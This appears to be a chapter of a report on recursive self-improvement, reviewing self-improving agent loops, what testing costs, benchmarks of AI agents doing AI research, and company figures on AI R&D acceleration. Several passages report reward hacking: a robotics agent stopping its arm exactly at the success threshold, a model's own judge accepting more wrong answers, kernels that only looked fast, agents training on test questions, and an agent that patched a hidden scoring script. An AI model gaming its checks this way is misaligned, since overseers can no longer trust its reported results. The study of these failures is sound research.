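The third figure matters most for recursion, because an improver and the system it works on usually change together. Suppose any improver adds 0.1 to the score of system A and 0.8 to the score of system B. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look eight times as good even though the two were equally capable. Researchers could discover this by swapping the improvers, but not by running the same loop for longer.

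Of the 26 studies, 22 reported results that favoured the new process, but many of them had compared something other than the new process against the old one. A common design runs the loop once with an improver that can change and once with an improver that stays fixed. The *Darwin Godel Machine* includes this comparison. The comparison shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run, but it does not isolate the improver's skill, because the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different systems.

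The four proper comparisons are small but encouraging. In three of them, the later improver did better. In one of these, MetaRSI, researchers gave each improver a copy of the same system and the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In the fourth comparison, which tested a 2024 system called STOP, the self-improved improver was better when it ran on GPT-4 but did not help with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. So an AI system has produced a better improver in at least a few narrow settings. Finding out whether the advantage would keep growing would take a series of such comparisons over many rounds.

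### When the score rises and the system does not

Der Spiegel (2026) reported that a self-improvement loop might stop after its first round if the AI cannot tell whether its own work is good. A bigger danger may be that the AI continues, accepting changes and reporting progress it hasn't made.

This can happen purely by luck. Suppose that an outer agent makes 99 proposals that have no effect at all, and that a noisy test scores each of them once. The first has a one-in-two chance of beating the original score. The second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on, so the expected number of accepted proposals is

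1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

AIDE²'s three runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore almost no evidence that AIDE² worked. Chen and colleagues' calculation is a reference point and doesn't describe the real runs, where many proposals were clearly harmful and some crashed. But it shows that without the separate benchmarks, a reader could not have told the seven improvements from luck.

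Luck inflates the score as well as the count. The best of 100 noisy scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so if the test's standard deviation is one point, 99 useless proposals would appear to produce a gain of about 2.5 points.

Reward hacking is harder to deal with, because repeating the test doesn't remove it. In a robotics experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, an agent modified its own skills for 123 rounds, and each accepted change had passed several tests, including one on a held-out task. The robot never completed its target task. The evaluator counted a reach as successful if the arm came within a certain distance of the object, and the agent had learned to stop the arm exactly at that distance.

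An evaluator that is itself a language model can fail in the same way. In another experiment, a model's own judge accepted 72% of the model's answers at first and 94% later, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges built on other companies' models also accepted many of the wrong answers, so adding a second AI judge is a weaker safeguard than it may seem.

AIDE²'s main protection is that the research agents never see the data that determines their grades. This seems to have made a real difference. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best agent on the scores the research agents could see, and lost only on the hidden data. A loop that relied on the visible scores could have accepted them.

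Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking directly, on a type of task that the loop had never used. The agents wrote GPU kernels, small programs that do one part of a neural network's arithmetic on a chip, and saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it looked more than 2% faster by itself but crashed during training or kept less than half of that speedup.

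| Agent | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| After step 47 | 39% |
| After step 85 | 32% |
| Production agent | 39% |

The fall from 55% to 32% is encouraging because nothing in the grade directly rewarded it, but 32% is still high for an unsupervised agent. One possible reason for the fall is that the final agent's prompts include a reminder that hidden data will determine the score, though Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which change was responsible. The percentages come from only 38 cases, and the final agent's lead over the production agent is only three cases. The Innermost Loop reported in July that Weco's first announcement gave 63% and 34%. The definition is broad, since it includes kernels that simply failed to work well in a new setting.

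Another of the final agent's changes is harder to interpret. The hidden scoring script for one task had a fault that made every test case fail if one did, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the evaluation when it might have exploited it. Still, the patch means that a research agent's code could affect how the hidden script ran, and Lenat had to close off much the same access after H59. The repair may also account for part of the rise in the grade, although it would not explain the results on the separate benchmarks.

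Hidden tests become less reliable the more a loop uses them to choose between candidates, because each choice favours candidates that happen to suit that particular test. The effect can be large. RRSI, a method for improving harnesses, normally discourages changes that are too specific to the tasks used for selection. When its designers switched this restraint off, the harness scored 92.8 on those tasks, the highest of any version, but averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar tasks, within a point of the harness they had started with.

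There are two reasonable remedies, both of which require more testing. One is to keep an additional set of tasks that the loop never uses for any decision, as Srikanth and colleagues did. The other is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Chen and colleagues cite an acceptance rule called REUSE, which accounts for how many times the loop has already used the same test. In its designers' experiments, the share of accepted changes that were not real improvements fell from as much as 20.7% to zero.

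### What testing costs

Testing already accounts for most of the tokens, or pieces of text, that these systems read and write. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens agents used while working through a series of tasks. The "RSI tax" is their name for the tokens used in trying to improve the agent rather than in doing the tasks. They compared several methods using two models, on 105 tasks from software projects and 89 tasks in a computer terminal.

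Three of the methods test proposed changes before adopting them. Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the harness, and EvoSkill builds a library of reusable instructions. Testing took up 74.8% of the tax for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. In every setting, these three methods spent more tokens on improving the agent than on doing the work.

Zhang and colleagues also tried something much simpler. After every four tasks, the model looked at any failures and revised a short note of advice to itself, which it then read before each later task. Nothing tested whether the new note was better than the old one. The results on the terminal tasks with one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were:

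| Method | Tasks solved | Total tokens (millions) | Tax, as a share of tokens spent on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 69.7% | 186 | 0% |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 899 | 393% |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 606 | 223% |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 763 | 314% |
| Short note | 78.7% | 215 | 0.1% |

The short note did at least as well as the three elaborate methods in all four combinations of model and task, and used about two-thirds fewer tokens on average. Its lead in accuracy is not very meaningful, because the gap between the note and Meta-Harness in this table is one task out of 89, and Zhang and colleagues ran the terminal tasks in only one order. The difference in token use is far too large to be due to that kind of chance.

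The comparison is somewhat unfair to the elaborate methods. EvoSkill and RRSI were designed to search once for a good system, on a fixed collection of tasks, and then use it many times. Here they had to keep updating as tasks arrived, with only two or four recent tasks to test on and little time to save as many tokens as the updates used. The harnesses that Meta-Harness found used 184 million tokens on the terminal tasks, compared with 214 million for the agent with the note. At that rate of saving, and with no further updates, it would take about 1,700 tasks to recover the 578 million tokens used to find them. A company whose agents do millions of tasks could easily justify this, but it would not be worthwhile for someone improving an agent for occasional use. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because nearly all the extra tokens for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were text that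 the model read, and providers charge different prices for reading, writing and rereading.

Writing the improvements took far fewer tokens than retesting existing versions. Across all the experiments, EvoSkill used 4.6 million tokens to write its instructions. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek alone, it used 497 million to retest versions it already had. Wen and colleagues found the same imbalance with optimisers.

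The imbalance is likely to get worse as a system improves. The number of test runs needed to distinguish a real gain of size *δ* from noise with standard deviation *σ* is roughly proportional to (*σ*/*δ*)², so halving the gain roughly quadruples the runs needed to confirm it. In AIDE²'s outer loop, some later proposals already differed from the current best by only 0.004 to 0.007, less than the variation between repeated runs of the same agent.

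## Tests of AI agents doing AI research

The agents in AIDE² worked on improving other agents, but most AI research is about models, data and training methods. Researchers have built many tests of how well agents do that work. In some, people set a goal and a program scores each attempt. In others, people supply only a research question, and the agent must decide how to answer it. Agents now beat skilled people on many of the scored tasks but have done poorly on the open-ended questions.

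### Speeding up and tuning a given program

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The new model edits the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

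Every model had the same task, so the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that models have got much better at this kind of work. It is much weaker evidence about real training runs. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and engineers have already spent years speeding up the code that trains frontier models. The comparison with people also covers only one working day, and someone with a week might get well beyond 4.

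Gains in production code have been far smaller. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. The routine presumably takes up only about a twentieth of the run, making this another example of Amdahl's law. A 1% saving is still worthwhile on a run that costs many millions of dollars.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is a simpler system that anyone with a suitable chip can run. An agent edits a training script, trains a tiny language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model's error on validation data falls. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a chapter of an online book, the agent tried roughly 700 edits to Karpathy's own training code and kept 20. Together, those 20 edits cut the time needed to reach the level of GPT-2 by 11%, and they were also effective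 on a model twice as deep. Such a low success rate is workable because each failed edit takes only five minutes of training.

It is less clear that the agent was doing research. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which such an agent's edits behaved much like a hyperparameter search, and the agent did worse than two older programs that search hyperparameters without a language model.

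### Changing how a model learns

Chi and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether agents improve the learning algorithm itself or only adjust the settings around it. It consists of ten research codebases, each with a different method for training or modifying a model. An agent has four hours on one chip to improve the method, and can check its ideas against an approximate measure that takes little compute. It submits only its code, which then runs from scratch for up to twelve hours. An evaluator that the agent has never had access to scores the resulting model. The original code gets the same hardware and time limit.

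To combine ten different measures, Chi and colleagues convert each to a scale on which 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the original method and 1 is the best value the measure can take. For any result better than the original,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − original) / (best possible − original)

One task is to remove weights from a language model while damaging it as little as possible. One submission reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 53.4 to 16.2. On a logarithmic scale, that is 30% of the way to perfect prediction, for a score of 0.37.

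Six systems, at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts and averaged 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent did worse than the code it started with. These averages look worse than they are because the top of the scale is unreachable on some tasks (no model could predict text perfectly). No human experts attempted the tasks, so there is no human score for comparison.

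Agents scored higher on average when they changed how the model learned. Of the 263 submissions with a change that could be classified, 122 did this, for example by altering the error that training tries to reduce or the rule for updating the weights, and they averaged 0.226. The other 141 altered only how the run went, such as how long it lasted, the learning rate, or which saved version of the model to keep, and they averaged 0.126. Chi and colleagues point out that stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so the change itself may not explain the whole difference. Much of the difference also comes from one reinforcement-learning task, on which several agents got perfect or near-perfect scores by having the model imitate optimal moves instead. Without that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

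Agents changed the learning method much more often when they had more time to reason. The share of submissions that did so rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. This is encouraging for automating the work, because a laboratory can pay for more reasoning. The best submissions also look like competent research. On a task to combine 72 trained models into one, an agent first built a faster way to test a combination, which cut the time per test from about 190 seconds to 0.38, and then used it to compare five methods.

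In PostTrainBench, agents do a whole stage of model development by post-training a small pretrained model in a fixed amount of time. The best agent in early 2026 averaged about 23%, less than half the score of the versions that the models' developers had post-trained. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that agents beat the human experts on the one part with a clear measure that was hard to game. Elsewhere, some agents reward hacked by training on the test questions or downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained.

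The same chapter describes the Meta-Agent Challenge, in which systems had a day to build a working agent from scratch. Only 5 of 39 configurations beat a version that a human engineer had built quickly. The same configuration could produce a working agent on one run and a broken one on the next, which matters a good deal if nobody is there to check which one works.

Companies also run private tests of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 57.9% on its "RSI Index", up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The index covers work such as debugging research systems, improving training recipes and helping improve another model. But as Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) notes, OpenAI has not published the full tasks or how it weights them, so 57.9% is neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close recursive self-improvement is.

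### Choosing experiments when the goal is fixed

All these tests combine two skills, deciding what to try and writing the code to try it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures only the first. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. Twenty-four human experts worked in the same way through the same coding agent, which was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

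There are eight tasks, covering such things as choosing pretraining data and training a model to resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task as the standard, and compared models with it by how much compute they needed:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed, for the same score

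If the expert needed 20 hours to reach a given score and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

This is the best evidence that research judgement is an ordinary skill that models can acquire. It also gives some support to Aschenbrenner's prediction that automated researchers would use scarce compute far more effectively than people do, although 2.3 is far below the factor of ten he had in mind. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, a substitution they call naive, and the model's probability that better research judgement alone could produce an AI takeoff rose from 51% to 88%.

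These results have several limitations. The experts could not use AI to design their experiments, although many researchers now would. The interval for Claude Fable 5.1 ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so the model may be no better than the experts. The multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a given score, and that speed has improved much faster than final scores. Relative to the experts, final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, so a poor choice of experiment soon became apparent.

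### A safety problem with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents did several days' research on an open problem in AI safety, namely whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. A weak model labels the training data, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from its labels. The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's score is

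share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. Two people working full time for a week put in perhaps 80 hours between them, so the agents worked about ten times as long. But a company can easily run more agents, while hiring more safety researchers is difficult, so the comparison is still a reasonable measure of what each could get done.

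In this project, which Anthropic presents as open-ended, the agents chose their own methods, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A score showed the agents throughout whether they were getting closer to a solution.

The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, probably because the agents had fitted their methods to the particular models and data used to compute the score. If so, more agents and more hours would have raised the score further without making the methods more useful.

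### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without using a score. They found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agent could not look up the answers. They gave the agent the central question of each paper and asked it to write its own paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

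The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, worked on two research questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running Claude, additional credit for chips, and internet access. People intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

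The engineering went very well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of eleven collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The papers were another matter:

| Criterion | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
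| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human teams' initial ones, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and spent most of the remaining time arguing that the detector it had failed to build was impossible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

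Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. So an evaluator that correctly rejects bad work may be of little use to an agent that can't think of anything better. The AI reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, which fits the bias towards approval that Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for with SoundnessBench. Because both papers were bad, nobody knows whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

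The agents also managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the agent made the opposite mistake and spent all the money in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. Its paper had most of the same faults.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same question in their own way. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases might explain a harsh score, but not why an agent stopped exploring after five hours. The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Anthropic has since released stronger ones, including the Opus 5.5 that beat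 Jaffe and Sherburn's experts, and in earlier trials Opus 4.8 did noticeably worse with its reasoning switched off. More capable models may do better, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have helped the model they tested.

### Judging a direction before the results are in

Researchers often have to choose a direction long before results can show whether it was right. Anthropic tested how well models make this choice, using records of its own researchers working with Claude. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of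 the time in April 2026.

Since Anthropic had picked these moments because the person went wrong, almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments at which the person had chosen well, and there the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Suppose a laboratory let the model make every such decision, and that a share *p* of them are ones the person would get wrong. The model would win more than half of the time only if

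0.64 × *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*) > 0.5

which requires *p* to be above about 68%. Few researchers are wrong that often. The calculation ignores how much each decision matters, and it relies on a judge that knew where the person's choice had led but could only guess where the model's would have. Still, it suggests that in early 2026 Claude was more useful for a second opinion than as a replacement.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred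 choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Although Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best models at practical tasks, they agreed close to 50% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve.

With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points. A stronger objection is that the standard is unreliable. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before their discussions, so picking good proposals is evidently hard for people too. Even a confident consensus may be wrong. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites two studies in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out.

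Kanke avoided part of this problem by running every experiment. He gave six models seven recent papers about language technology. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted their results and ranked them by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Other agents then attempted all 415. After assessing the outcomes, AI auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way most researchers would not have thought of.

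The models' rankings were little better than the order in which they had written down their experiments. A model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written down first did only 3 points worse, a difference that could easily be chance. Models tended to write down the obvious ideas first and then rank their ideas in roughly the order they had written them. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in a team. Kanke had no human researchers to compare the models with, and two of his three auditors were models that also took part, so the results are evidence of a weakness in the models but don't show whether people would do better.

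*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals written by six AI models with the papers that human scientists published in 2026. The models had read the research literature as it stood in 2025. They found the same general topics and methods as the scientists, but rarely the specific approaches. Experts who reviewed the work without knowing its origin thought the proposals furthest from any human paper were the weakest, so these do not seem to have been good ideas that everyone else had missed.

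Feedback is probably the main reason these findings differ from those of Jaffe and Sherburn, whose best model was a better judge than the experts. In their tasks, a model can make a mediocre guess, see the score within hours and adjust, which models are very good at. In the other tests, it must choose before it has seen any results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were in between, because they had plenty of experimental results but no feedback on whether these were enough to answer the question.

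### Where people could step back

Together, the tests suggest that a laboratory could already remove people from one part of the work with little loss. When results are easy to score reliably, agents can propose changes, test them and keep the best, and a person approving each step would mostly slow them down. But people chose the goal and wrote the scoring rules in every test where the agents did well.

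Weak judgement also matters less when experiments are cheap. In Kanke's study, an agent working alone cost about $15 per paper, including running all five of its experiments, or roughly $8 for each experiment that turned out sound, valuable and new. At that price, a laboratory can run every proposal without ranking them. It cannot do the same with large training runs, where choosing badly would cost the most. Those runs have too little in common with a 45-minute experiment for these tests to settle how well an agent would choose between them.

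Some of the failures look fairly easy to fix. A harness could force an agent to start over after several bad reviews, or stop it from finishing with half its budget left. Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar by asking Claude Fable 5 to improve their harness after the early trials. The model rewrote rules throughout the harness based on a single example, and none of its changes addressed the main problems.

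Failures are hardest to catch when the score looks excellent. An unsupervised laboratory that relied on the agents' 97% score would have concluded that it had nearly solved the problem of supervising stronger models. An agent could run the further test on production models, but only if a person or another system had decided that the 97% score was not enough evidence.

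## Measurements from inside AI companies

Only AI companies can see how much AI contributes to the models they build, and they began publishing figures on it in 2026. The companies counted different things, so their figures are compatible even where they seem to conflict. Anthropic's engineers produced more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but its models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Google used AI to write most of its production code and reported no significant speed-up.

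### What each company counts

Before Claude Code came out in early 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code. For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude's share was more than 80% and that code per engineer had risen eightfold. An October securities filing, covered by Infobae, put Claude's share above 90% in September and code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. The rise from 8 to 45 times within one quarter is so steep that the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Tom's Hardware notes that the second-quarter figures were unaudited and came out days after Anthropic filed to go public.

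A count of lines of code doesn't show who decided what to write. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic therefore estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, which is a weakness because models often rate AI work leniently. But a constant bias would not explain a rise from less than 1% to 26%, so the share has probably risen a good deal even if the level is wrong.

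*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends this trend and calculates that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His calculation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was, but Anthropic presumably handed over the easiest work first.

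OpenAI has published more about how much its agents work and how often they succeed. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI's research labour would have roughly quadrupled. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI has not shown this. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

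OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction to carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November, its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

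These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents, so a change in the rate can mislead in either direction. The rate can fall even as the agents improve, because researchers who trust them more will give them harder tasks, and it can rise because researchers stop assigning tasks they have learned the agents do badly. The September figures are also limited because an AI classifier judged success and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

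Google DeepMind's account was much more cautious. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported the company's findings that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November.

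Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely, to include any help from AI in building the next model. In that sense the two statements are nearly consistent, because AI could contribute a lot to each new model without making models arrive faster. Alternatively, something may have changed in the autumn. An interview is weaker evidence than an index, and Google has not published figures showing a speed-up since October.

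### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Google's October figures suggest that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without speeding up very much. One reason is that coding is only part of the job, and another is that code can pass its tests and still be unusable. Research listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' changes that passed the SWE-bench tests. METR (2025) had earlier found that an agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

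Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026.

Even good code written by AI may be less valuable than the code that engineers used to write, because people do more of a task when it becomes easier. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would never have assigned someone to them for four years, so counting them as four years of saved labour would be a mistake.

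Still, an eightfold rise in code is hard to dismiss. Kwa, who inferred from it that researchers had become more than twice as productive, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as code from before 2025. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that coding makes up a share *s* of research, that the rest of the work is unchanged, and that the two combine so that

gain in research output = (gain in the value of code)^*s*

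If *s* is one third and the value of code rises eightfold along with its volume, research output doubles. If the extra lines are less useful and the value of code rises only threefold, output rises by a factor of 1.4. With the newer figure of 45, and lines as valuable as before, output would rise by a factor of about 3.6. A company can't choose between these estimates without knowing the value of its extra code, which a line count doesn't measure.

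### Asking people and timing them

Surveys avoid the problems with counting lines of code, but people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI if its technical staff could do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

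The staff may have been answering a narrower question, since Anthropic asked about output on projects they would have worked on anyway. Such answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In METR's survey, the median reported gain was 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work, but 3 times in their speed. Someone who writes three drafts in the time they used to take for one has tripled their speed, but their employer may need only the best draft. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

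Surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. Anthropic used a survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

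A controlled trial that METR ran in early 2025 is the best reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work. Experienced developers worked on real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

This result no longer describes current tools. After a second trial, METR (2026) reported in February that newer models probably do speed developers up. But the method had become less reliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they were withholding some tasks from the trial for this reason, and the most enthusiastic AI users were probably not taking part. METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the speedup.

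A small example shows how holding back tasks lowers the estimate. Suppose 100 tasks would each take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers withhold 25 of the tasks that AI speeds up, because they don't want to risk having to do them by hand, the trial covers 75 tasks, only a third of which benefit, and measures a saving of about 17%. Developers will hold back more tasks as AI improves, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable as the effect grows.

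The trials also covered individual tasks in ordinary software projects. Researchers at an AI lab might save far more time than these developers did and still have to wait for the same training runs.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most informative study so far looked at how fast the models themselves were improving. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free to do the work. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

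METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale on which Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate of the feedback loop. The calculation compares two rates:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The main estimate was 1.9, which means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

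METR could include models that Anthropic had never released, and dated each one from the day most employees could use it. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could plausibly argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The newer internal models continue the steeper trend, which makes a single jump less likely. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

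The estimate depends a good deal on how METR did the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which is needed to put scores from many different tests on one scale. This assumption matters more as models approach full marks, because a small difference in score may then represent either a small or a large difference in ability. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are getting closer to that point. METR found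 that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 is the better guide to the estimate's uncertainty.

The lower figure of 1.4 also needs explaining. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A related worry is that Anthropic may simply have had a slow period before October 2025. If its models gained 10 points a year in that period when 13 would have been normal, a later rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the measured rate but only about 1.5 times the normal one. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

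All the figures in the table are above 1, which is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has accelerated, but much weaker evidence that its pace has doubled. METR also based its judgement on other internal evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with the judgement.

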